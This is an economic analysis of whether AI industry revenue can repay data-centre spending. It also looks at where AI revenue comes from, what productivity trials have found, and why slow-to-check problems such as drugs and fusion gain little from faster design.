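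The sum of $118 billion and $157 billion is $275 billion, but it counts some money twice. When a business pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing, both companies record revenue, although only the first payment comes from outside the industry. Revenue from final customers probably lies between $118 billion and $275 billion. This range excludes advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter, up 26 per cent. Better AI may explain part of the rise, but Meta does not sell AI as a separate service on any comparable scale.

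It is fairer to compare this revenue with spending in 2025 than with all of the spending in 2026, since many of the data centres are unfinished. On the same assumptions, with a five-year life, repaying the $410 billion spent in 2025 requires about $190 billion of annual revenue, which is inside the range. The industry is therefore plausibly earning enough to repay its 2025 spending, leaving aside whatever it still owes on earlier years.

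Repaying the 2026 spending would take another $335 billion of revenue a year, and 2027 spending of $1.2 trillion would add about $535 billion. By 2028, repaying all three years of spending would take about $1.06 trillion a year, nearly four times the top of the current range, so revenue would have to almost double in each of the next two years. Google Cloud is growing that fast, but AWS and Azure are not.

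A similar calculation is possible for Amazon alone. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. That would raise them from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion, a gain of $177 billion. Suppose Amazon spends $220 billion in 2026 and, as Morgan Stanley expects, about 50 per cent more in 2027. If the computers last five years, the yearly charge and running costs on both years' spending also come to $177 billion. Even on Jassy's forecast, the new sales would only just cover these costs, leaving nothing for staff or tax. If the computers last three years, the new sales would fall $76 billion a year short, and if they last eight, $42 billion a year would be left over. Some of the spending goes to Amazon's shops and warehouses, so AWS has less to recover than this assumes, but Jassy also has good reason to give investors a high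 forecast.

### Why Morgan Stanley expects high returns

Morgan Stanley's estimates look far better than this. They use the return on invested capital, which is after-tax operating profit divided by the money put in. 李's report gives the bank's figures for three kinds of business.

| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting out chips | $23bn | 31% |
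| Model developer selling access to its models on its own computers | $30.4bn | 46% |
| Model developer doing the same on rented computers | $40.5bn | 25% |

A developer with its own computers would make $17.9 billion a year after tax from each gigawatt, and dividing that by 46 per cent gives the price of about $39 billion used earlier. At that price and a 10 per cent cost of capital, the annuity formula plus running costs gives a required revenue of about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt if chips last five years and $17.9 billion if they last three. Chip life is therefore a secondary concern at the bank's prices, because a cloud company that actually collects $23 billion per gigawatt would recover its money even with three-year chips.

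The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that customers will buy so much capacity at those prices. Morgan Stanley expects the four companies' computing capacity to grow from about 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. Renting out the additional 108 gigawatts at $23 billion per gigawatt would bring in about $2.5 trillion a year. The bank forecasts that businesses will spend $812 billion on AI in 2027. Hyperscalers will use a lot of the capacity themselves, for search, advertising and training their own models, and consumers will pay for some of it. Even so, returns calculated for one busy data centre may not hold when capacity has quadrupled. Fibre carriers could have calculated a good return on one cable at 2000 prices in the same way.

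The third row of the table describes something close to what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and neither is earning 25 per cent. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second, largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Its growth also slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's operating loss was about $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to GameBusiness.jp's Japanese report *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The estimate is for a model that already exists and has paying customers, but a developer also trains the next model, usually before the current one has paid for itself.

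The evidence is better for hyperscalers. AWS's operating profit for the quarter rose to $17.8 billion from $11.4 billion a year earlier, and Google Cloud's rose to $11.1 billion from $3.6 billion. 中财网 cites a research note that puts the return on hyperscalers' new capital at nearly 40 per cent, against a cost of capital of about 8 per cent. Some of the costs will appear later, because companies don't record depreciation on data centres still under construction.

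In May, Oxford Economics' *Beginning Of The End Or The End Of The Beginning?* (2026) found no evidence of falling returns or profit margins. This was true of Amazon, whose third-quarter operating margin was its highest ever, but Meta's margin fell from 40 per cent to 20 per cent in a year as its costs rose 68 per cent.

### Negative cash flow, debt and the $2 trillion estimate

Sceptics put more weight on free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft's was still positive, and Hood expects it to remain positive through the company's 2027 financial year.

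A negative figure is limited evidence of a bad investment, because any company that spends more on building than it earns will show one, even if all its projects succeed. Alphabet's figure is also partly due to timing, because the company tied up $17.4 billion of cash in items such as inventory and unpaid bills. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, and it has started selling complete systems built on its own AI chips.

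Negative cash flow means outside investors now carry more of the risk. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and bought back no shares. At the start of the year, Société Générale estimated that Meta, Alphabet and Oracle together would need to raise $86 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley puts the four hyperscalers' new borrowing at $238 billion this year but expects it to fall to $90 billion in 2028, as their operating cash flow rises from $739 billion to $1.23 trillion. Ren and Reinicke point out that today's AI giants have less debt relative to earnings than companies such as WorldCom had.

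Long contracts add to the obligations. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Anthropic has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing, about thirteen years of revenue at its current rate. At least $44.9 billion of that goes to Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the machines. Such a commitment is a liability for the developer, and the cloud company counts it in its backlog of future sales, which depends on customers being able to pay. Microsoft's backlog is $677 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1*, and Amazon's is $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

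In the best-known sceptical estimate, published in September 2025, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to fund the computing that customers will want, and that they would probably fall $800 billion short. Bain started from $500 billion of capital expenditure a year and assumed that a healthy cloud company can spend about a quarter of its sales on it. The annuity method gives a lower figure. Five years of spending at $500 billion a year, on assets with a five-year life, would need about $1.15 trillion of annual revenue. Bain's ratio comes from past cloud businesses and leaves more room for tax, other costs and profit. The four hyperscalers are already spending well over $500 billion a year, so both methods now give higher figures than they would have in 2025.

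Almost everyone who publishes these figures has something to gain from them. Banks such as Morgan Stanley earn fees when technology companies sell bonds and shares, and consultancies sell advice to companies worried about AI. Anthropic's results come from its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for selling shares to the public, although a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks being sued. OpenAI's figures are the ones it chose to give its own investors.

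Hyperscalers also gain when customers they have invested in rise in value. Alphabet made $99 billion in the second quarter from its stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic and lost $8.7 billion on such holdings in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Operating profit excludes these gains and losses, so it better shows whether the data centres are earning a return.

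### The autumn sell-off

Investors began to lose patience in late October. Meta's shares fell when it raised its spending plans and reported negative free cash flow. Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value on 29 October, the day after it published its results. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that this was Alphabet's worst day since it went public in 2004. Analysts blamed the core search business, though Hong thinks shareholders were also reacting to the spending.

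Amazon's shares fell 7 per cent that evening, even though AWS had just had its fastest growth in nearly five years. The company's overall results had missed forecasts, and investors worried about how much cash it was using. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) attributes the fall to AI spending. Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5 per cent after its results on 28 October. It had beaten forecasts, spent less than analysts expected and kept its free cash flow positive. Investors seem to have worried less about AI itself than about companies spending more cash than they earn.

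According to D'Innocenzio, the worries extended beyond these four companies to the whole AI industry after its rush to build data centres and fill them with chips. On 5 November 中财网 reported that the AI investment boom had set off a correction in technology shares. It cited a forecast from the data firm FactSet that the hyperscalers' free cash flow would turn negative in 2026 and 2027, and said the companies were raising money through bonds, private credit and asset-backed securities. According to the research note it summarised, the correction was temporary because computing capacity was still in short supply.

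OpenAI's revenue was still running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, had already quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability". US shares sank again on 4 December, which Xinhua attributed to worries about OpenAI's revenue.

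OpenAI matters to shareholders in its suppliers, even if they own no part of OpenAI. By January it had committed more than $1 trillion to AI infrastructure. If its revenue stalls, the cloud companies that built data centres for it will have to find other tenants.

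## Where does AI revenue come from now, and has the easy market run out?

Businesses pay for most of the AI sold today, and much of that spending is on using AI to write software. Sceptics who argue that, beyond consumer internet services, only hard problems like fusion remain overlook this market for ordinary paid work.

### Who pays

AI developers charge business customers mainly by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Anthropic reports this usage revenue separately from subscriptions. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, gives $26.3 billion of usage revenue and $6.9 billion of subscription revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first-half figures in 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) leaves about $13.2 billion from usage and $3.7 billion from subscriptions in the third quarter.

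OpenAI sells consumer subscriptions, business products, developer access to its models, and advertising. Business customers provided just over half of its $10 billion in third-quarter revenue (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). The table multiplies the third-quarter figures by four.

| Source of revenue | Yearly rate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage | about $53bn | Mostly businesses |
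| Anthropic, subscriptions | about $15bn | Individuals and offices |
| OpenAI, business | just over $20bn | Businesses and developers |
| OpenAI, consumer | just under $20bn | Subscribers, plus $1bn to $2bn from advertisers |

The total is $108 billion, a little below the $118 billion used earlier, because OpenAI's sales rate at the end of the quarter was above its average for the quarter. Businesses provide about two-thirds of this revenue if all of Anthropic's subscribers are individuals, and about four-fifths if they are all businesses.

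The business share is probably rising. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's business revenue had more than doubled since July. The same report put OpenAI's total revenue at almost $70 billion a year, an estimate later lowered to about $50 billion, so its growth rates may also be too high.

Neither company publishes a total for coding. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Code, its coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a run rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, when the whole company was earning about $14 billion a year. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. Willison (2026) quotes a description of Anthropic's method, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and monthly subscription revenue by 12. The Claude Code figure excludes revenue from programmers who use Anthropic's models through other companies' tools.

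Spending per user is a better measure of coding's importance. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each office worker on Anthropic's enterprise plan who doesn't use Claude Code. They pay about 20 times as much for the top 5 per cent of Claude Code users on the same plan, or roughly $18,000 a year each.

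A small number of customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, 74 per cent came from 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 over the past year, and the rest came from about 40 million smaller ones. The five largest provided about a quarter. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5 to 7 per cent came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think many of them were copying its models by training their own on the answers. Anthropic would lose that revenue if it enforced its rules.

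Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from about 11 per cent in 2023. These companies collect a fee on each sale and also rent computers to Anthropic. Anthropic's computing bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $39 billion. That equals a quarter of the $157 billion increase in the three companies' yearly cloud sales, although Anthropic pays some of it to SpaceX and other suppliers. Cloud rental is therefore a large AI business, but much of it depends on the developers in the table finding customers.

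AI also earns money inside older advertising businesses. *The $635 Billion Question* (ucintelligence, 2026) credits AI with more than $60 billion a year at Meta, the amount advertisers spend through the company's automated tools. That must overstate what AI added, since Meta's advertising revenue grew by only about $36 billion in 2025 and many of those advertisers would have bought space anyway. The newsletter also reports that one improved model raised clicks on Facebook adverts by 3.5 per cent. If all of Meta's advertising revenue rose by the same percentage, the gain would be about $7 billion a year. Most of this work uses models that choose which advert to show, rather than chatbots.

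Science hardly appears in these accounts. Sacra notes that Anthropic has not disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research.

### Are the consumer markets full?

The number of people online supports the sceptics. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world's population, used the internet in 2025. Most of the 2.2 billion still offline lived in poorer countries, where each new user is worth less to advertisers. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about 95 per cent by the mid-2020s.

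Time online has stopped growing too. DataReportal, which compiles surveys of internet users, put the average at 6 hours 58 minutes a day in its 2022 report and 6 hours 38 minutes in its 2025 report. A new service now has to take time from other online services, whereas in 2000 it could take time from television or attract people who were not yet online.

Advertising spending may also have a ceiling. In data from the forecaster Robert Coen, total US advertising stayed between about 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of GDP from the 1950s to the 2000s, through the arrival of television and then the web. Internet advertising grew within that range by taking money from older media. By the Interactive Advertising Bureau's count, it rose from $8 billion in 2000, less than 0.1 per cent of US GDP, to $259 billion in 2024, about 0.9 per cent. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less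 than $10 billion in 2022.

Consumer internet revenue has not levelled off as user numbers and time spent online have. Meta's advertising sales rose 22 per cent in 2025, several times as fast as the economy, and its total revenue was growing faster still in late 2026. Companies can earn more from the same users and hours by choosing adverts better or by taking more advertising from television. That growth must slow eventually if total advertising stays at its old share of GDP.

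### Are chatbots a new market or a replacement for search?

The market has had room for two new services to grow very large. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, less than four years after its launch. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra.

They earn little from each person, however. OpenAI's consumer revenue is less than $20 a year per weekly user, because most people use the free version. The Stanford estimate given earlier puts American users' consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion a year, several times what consumers worldwide pay the two developers. Chatbots have therefore created a new consumer market with a large social return but a modest private one.

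Advertising is the obvious way to close that gap, and OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown fast from a small base. Its annualized run rate reached $1 billion in August and $2 billion before the holiday season. It then rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure projects a seasonal spike over a whole year. It is also unclear whether the adverts work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results.

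At $3 billion a year, ChatGPT's advertising would be 0.8 per cent of the revenue of Google Services, the division that contains search and YouTube. Hong puts that division's third-quarter revenue at $96.3 billion. Alphabet's overall growth and its cloud division's growth imply that Google Services earned about $87 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so it grew by about 11 per cent. The division has therefore added more than ten times as much yearly revenue as ChatGPT's adverts bring in.

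If chatbots are hurting search, they have so far only slowed its growth. Google's search advertising was growing by 17 per cent at the end of 2025, faster than earlier that year, as Google put AI answers into its results. The 11 per cent covers a wider division and isn't directly comparable, but analysts blamed the core search business for Alphabet's fall in October. When someone asks ChatGPT for a hotel instead of searching, Google may lose several dollars and OpenAI may earn almost nothing. Their combined revenue could then shrink even as people use both services more.

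### What an answer costs

Serving a web page costs almost nothing. Sending a 2-megabyte page out of Amazon's data centres costs about 0.02 cents at the standard list price of 9 cents a gigabyte.

Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes, according to Sacra. A short answer that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 costs a business customer 1.4 cents, about 80 times the cost of serving a web page. An agent that fixes a bug in a program has to read the code, change it, run the tests and read the results, often many times over. If it reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000, the bill is $9, about the cost of serving 50,000 web pages. Anthropic gives discounts for text that the model has already read, so the real bill may be much smaller, but it still grows with the length of the task.

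These are prices, and Anthropic's own costs are lower. It spent 58 cents of every dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. Some of that pays for training new models, so the cost of serving customers must be below 58 cents, though Anthropic doesn't say how far below. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the share had fallen from 251 per cent in early 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It then rose when Anthropic rented extra computers at short notice. Nolan reports that the operating margin, adjusted to exclude share-based pay and a charitable charge, fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent as a result.

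The hypothetical internet service described earlier made a profit of $440 million a year from 100 million users who each cost 10 cents to serve. If computing took 58 per cent of its revenue instead, its profit would be $160 million. AI can be a good business with computing costs at that level, but growth does less to raise its margins.

Free users are a bigger problem for chatbots than they were for websites. Anthropic counts the computing they use as a sales and marketing expense, while a chatbot funded by advertising has to cover that cost from adverts. If computing takes 58 per cent of the price of Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet model, the short answer above costs about 0.4 cents to serve. OpenAI's Cyber Monday rate implies advertising revenue of roughly $3 a user a year, which would pay for two such answers a day. OpenAI's costs may be lower because it can use smaller models for simple questions.

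The cost of using AI is falling quickly. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. In Covello's example from 2024, AI updated his team's models of companies at six times the cost of people. Four cuts of 40 per cent would bring that to about 0.8 times the cost, so AI that is too expensive for a task can become cheaper than people within a few model generations.

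Falling prices help customers more reliably than they help developers. After a 40 per cent price cut, customers have to run 67 per cent more tasks before the developer's revenue recovers. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because usage grew.

### Is paid knowledge work the missing market?

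Knowledge work means jobs such as programming, accounting, law and administration, in which people mostly handle information. AI companies can charge far more for tools that help with this work than consumer internet services can charge, because the buyer compares the price with a salary. A company that pays a programmer $150,000 a year can spend $18,000 on AI for that person and come out ahead if output rises by more than 12 per cent. The tools are also fairly easy to deliver, because the worker already has a computer and can check the output before using it.

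The revenue figures support this objection to the sceptical argument. Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in a year without any breakthrough in drugs or energy. Its existing business customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Sales may still have plenty of room to grow. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that these payments were less than 0.1 per cent of the companies' total expenses in the third quarter. She also quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software.

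Yet most of the spending so far is on the kind of knowledge work that suits AI best. Code can often be checked by running tests, so a programmer can let an agent try several times. There is no such test for a legal opinion or a marketing plan. The gap between $75 a month and $1,500 a month suggests that few office workers outside programming have found as much for AI to do.

By the earlier estimate, repaying the data centres requires about $1.06 trillion in revenue a year by 2028. At $75 a month each, it would take nearly 1.2 billion paying workers to raise that much, about a third of everyone employed in the world. At $18,000 a year each, it would take 59 million, more than most estimates of the number of professional programmers. Other revenue, including advertising and ordinary cloud services, will cover part of the sum, but the industry needs either a large price rise for ordinary office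 work or many more occupations that use agents as heavily as programmers do.

Customers can also leave. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, co-founder of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". The report also included a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The programming company Cursor has already built on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that anyone can download. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it.

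Most customers have made no long-term commitment. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than one quarter's sales, and owed $69.8 billion under its computing contracts over the next twelve months. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that 70 per cent of Anthropic's main computing deals, by value, are non-cancellable.

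### What controlled trials have found

Revenue shows that companies are willing to buy AI, but not that it makes their workers more productive. Randomised trials test the effect on productivity directly, by choosing at random who gets the tool.

Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to a coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks a week. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent.

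The research group METR got the opposite result in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Companies that judge AI by asking their staff may therefore overestimate how much time it saves.

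METR repeated the work with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial were now about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the range ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were about 4 per cent faster, also within the margin of error. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains, and METR concluded it needed a different design. The participants' reluctance to work without AI is itself some evidence that they value it.

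Trials outside programming show smaller changes. In a six-month experiment published in 2025, Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 workers at 66 companies, randomly choosing who got an AI assistant in their email, document and meeting software. People who used it spent two hours less on email each week, but the researchers could not detect any change in the amount or kind of work they did.

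Relying on AI may also leave workers less skilled later. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. They reported in 2026 that the AI group did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin and scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of what they had learned.

All of these trials used older tools than the agents that now bring in most of the revenue. They are good evidence that gains vary widely between tasks, but weaker evidence of how large the gains are today.

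### Adoption without much profit

AI use at work is widespread but mostly light. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it daily. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 37 per cent of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

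Light use explains part of the flat figure. Suppose the 16 per cent of staff who use AI daily become 15 per cent more productive on a third of their work. The company's output then rises by 0.16 × 0.15 × 0.33, or about 0.8 per cent, which is hard to detect among normal changes in sales. Companies may also let staff keep some of the saved time, or pass the savings on to customers when competitors have the same tools. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found average time savings of about 3 per cent. They found no effect on pay or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 1 per cent.

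Evidence from the whole economy gives the same impression. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI are "debatable and not large". He estimated that data-centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, but that figure reflects spending on AI rather than benefits from using it.

### The productivity J-curve

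In their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology pays off only after companies redesign their work, retrain staff and rebuild their data. Accountants record most of this spending as ordinary expense, although it creates lasting value. Weak early figures may therefore be a poor guide to AI's eventual returns.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees and produces $10 million of output a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign how it handles claims, and output falls to $9 million that year. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the insurer has also produced a new way of working that may be worth $1 million or more. Two years later, all 100 employees are handling claims again and output reaches $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 15 per cent above where it began. That overstates the improvement,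 because part of the extra output is a return on the redesign, an investment left out of the productivity figures. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

The three economists applied this to computer hardware and software. Once they counted the hidden investment, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. The estimate depends on share prices, though, because they infer a company's unrecorded investment from how far its market value exceeds its visible assets. If part of the price is a bubble, the method counts the bubble as investment. Whether the share prices of AI companies include a bubble is in dispute in 2026.

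Evidence from individual businesses is more direct. Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Census data on American manufacturers and found that productivity tended to fall after a factory adopted AI, though firms that had adopted early had better growth later. Most of that AI was factory software for prediction and control, so the result may not apply to language models in offices.

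McKinsey's flat 37 per cent fits the bottom of a J-curve, but the figure would look the same if AI did little for most companies. The theory can also be used to excuse disappointment indefinitely, since electronic computing took about fifty years to produce its surge. A test needs a date and a list of the companies that should gain first. If the theory is right, businesses that reorganised around AI in 2025 and 2026 should, by about 2030, produce noticeably more per worker than similar businesses that only bought subscriptions. If they have finished the retraining and redesign and still don't, the J-curve is the wrong explanation. A sharp rise in output per worker at companies that changed nothing about their work would also count against it, because the reorganisation would not have been what mattered.

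## Why are some valuable problems hard to turn into products?

Code sells well partly because a programmer can run it and see within minutes whether it works, which isn't possible with a new medicine or a fusion reactor. Sceptics usually call such problems "hard", a word that covers at least six separate obstacles. Language models help with some of these far more than others.

### Six causes of difficulty

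Some results are slow or expensive to check. A search user can tell in seconds whether a page helps, but the maker of a self-driving car has to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. That takes many miles because deaths are rare, at about 1.2 for every 100 million miles on US roads. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *N* million miles without a death would be e^(−0.012*N*), which falls to 5 per cent at about 250 million miles. A company with 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would therefore need about five years without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were safer. Injuries are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

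Driving errors can also be grave even when they are rare. A search engine that gives a poor first result once in a hundred searches is excellent, but a car that makes a dangerous mistake once in a hundred trips is unusable. The car's developers have to find and fix ever more unusual cases, and handling the last 1 per cent of cases can cost more than handling the first 99.

Scarce data is another obstacle. Language models learned from text and code that people had already put online, but there is almost no data on fusion plasmas that produce most of their own heat. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that particle physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their many theories. He doubts that much smarter physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He thinks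 biologists have plenty of data, but too little that isolates one effect from thousands of others.

Collecting better data often requires physical experiments, which are hard to speed up. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Researchers can't always run experiments at the same time, because one may depend on the result of another.

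Regulation delays the first sale. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, while a search engine could go online without approval. Amodei thinks the bureaucracy around clinical trials adds unnecessary delay, and he names nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Approval also helps companies sell drugs, because it gives doctors a reason to trust a drug they could not test themselves.

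The remaining obstacle is the capital a company needs before its first sale. Suppose investors spend an amount *K* today on a project that pays off after *T* years with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. At a cost of capital *r*, the payoff from a success has to be at least

*K*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

At a 10 per cent cost of capital, a website that costs $25 million, takes two years and has a one-in-ten chance of success must be worth about $300 million if it works, or 12 times its cost. A $1 billion project with the same odds that takes ten years must be worth about $26 billion, or 26 times its cost.

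The table scores five products on each obstacle, from 0 (minor) to 2 (serious). The scores are rough judgements.

| Obstacle | Web search | Coding | Driving | Drugs | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or costly checking | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Scarce data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical experiments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rare but grave errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Regulation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
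| Capital before the first sale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Coding scores 1 for errors because tests can miss a security flaw. It also scores 1 for capital because training a model is expensive, although the developer can sell the same model for many other uses. Fusion scores 1 for checking because researchers can measure the energy from a test within moments but need years to learn whether the reactor's parts will last.

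A single obstacle can be enough to prevent sales, so adding up the columns would be misleading. Drugs have the worst scores, yet drug companies have earned large profits for decades, helped by patents and by knowing what regulators will ask for. Fusion scores slightly better, but nobody has sold any fusion electricity.

### How much can one faster step speed up the whole?

A language model can read papers, write simulation code and draft an application to a regulator, but it can't make cells grow faster. The value of the help depends on how much of the project consists of work the model can do. If a share *s* of a process runs *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

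1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project consists of three years of design and seven of building, testing and waiting for approval, *s* is 0.3. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, design takes 0.3 years and the project takes 7.3, a speed-up of 1.37. If design becomes instantaneous, the project still takes seven years, a speed-up of 1.43. That saves less than four months beyond the tenfold improvement in design, so developers of ever better models would have little more to offer a customer with such a project.

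Software is a much better case. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work on a program, making that part ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be at most ten times as fast.

Getting to market sooner helps investors. For the $1 billion project, finishing in 7.3 years instead of ten cuts the payoff they need from $26 billion to $20 billion. But doubling the chance of success to one in five, without saving any time, cuts it to $13 billion. An AI tool that helps a company choose which projects to pursue could therefore be worth more than one that designs faster. But the company would have to wait years to find out whether the tool had improved its choices.

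### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies and call the limiting steps weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the quality of its other parts could not make up for the failure.

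Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Activities that improve more slowly, including many services, take up a growing share. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve."

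Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a production function of the same type. In its simplest form it is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done. The symbol σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one task with another when prices change. If the price of a task falls by 1 per cent relative to the others, people use about σ per cent more of it relative to the others.

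If σ is 2, halving a task's relative price makes people use four times as much of it, so they spend twice as much on it. If σ is 0.3, they use only about 23 per cent more and spend 38 per cent less. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task.

The table applies the function to two equally important tasks. One speeds up and the output of the other stays fixed.

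| σ | Total output if one task speeds up tenfold | If it speeds up without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times as high | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times |

The middle row matches what Amdahl's law gives when half of a process speeds up. The gains are larger in Jones and Tonetti's full model because workers move to the remaining tasks when machines take over theirs.

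Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because companies that replace workers with machines are partly automating new tasks, which σ doesn't measure.

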